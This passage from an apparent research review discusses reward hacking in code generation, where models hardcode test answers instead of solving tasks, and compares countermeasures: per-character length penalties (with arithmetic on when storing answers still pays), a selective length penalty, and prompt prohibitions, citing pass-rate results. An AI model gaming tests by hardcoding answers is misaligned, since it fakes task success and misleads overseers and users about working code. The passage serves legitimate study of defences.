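A penalty on program length is the simplest version to try. *MONA* (2025), a study of multi-step reward hacking, used one to discourage overly long code. The reward was the share of tests the code passed, minus 0.002 per character, which came to a penalty of 0.2 to 1.0 for typical answers.

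At that rate, each 27-character row of T lowers the reward by 0.054. If there are n tests, storing the answer to one of them adds 1/n to the reward, so storing answers gives a net gain only when there are 18 or fewer tests. The penalty also applies to code that doesn't store answers. With 40 tests, the model would lose reward by adding a 27-character condition that only one test needs. Whether such a penalty reduces hardcoding in practice seems to be an open question.

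There is some evidence that penalizing length hurts performance, though it concerns the length of a model's responses, not of its programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains models to judge code. With a constant length penalty, the median response shortened from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, and the success rate fell from 62.3 to 59.1 percent.

The study's main method is more selective. It penalizes a successful response only if it is long compared with other top-scoring attempts at the same problem, and only if at least a quarter of all attempts earned the top reward. Applying this method to programs is only a proposal, but it would penalize T when many other attempts had passed with shorter programs. It would mostly spare a table of dialing codes, because the other successful attempts would be tables of about the same length.

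Forbidding the shortcut in the prompt may be easier. When Linghu and Wang did so, every passing program solved its equation, and the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 points. Of the 125 runs that had returned the exact formula, 107 now passed by solving the equation, so the agent had already been able to solve it. Adikari and Herath's prompt also prohibited hardcoding, yet 38 percent of the methods contained no attempt to compute an answer. Their models were weaker and had to write hundreds of solutions without checking any, so a prohibition may work only when the model can solve the task without hardcoding.
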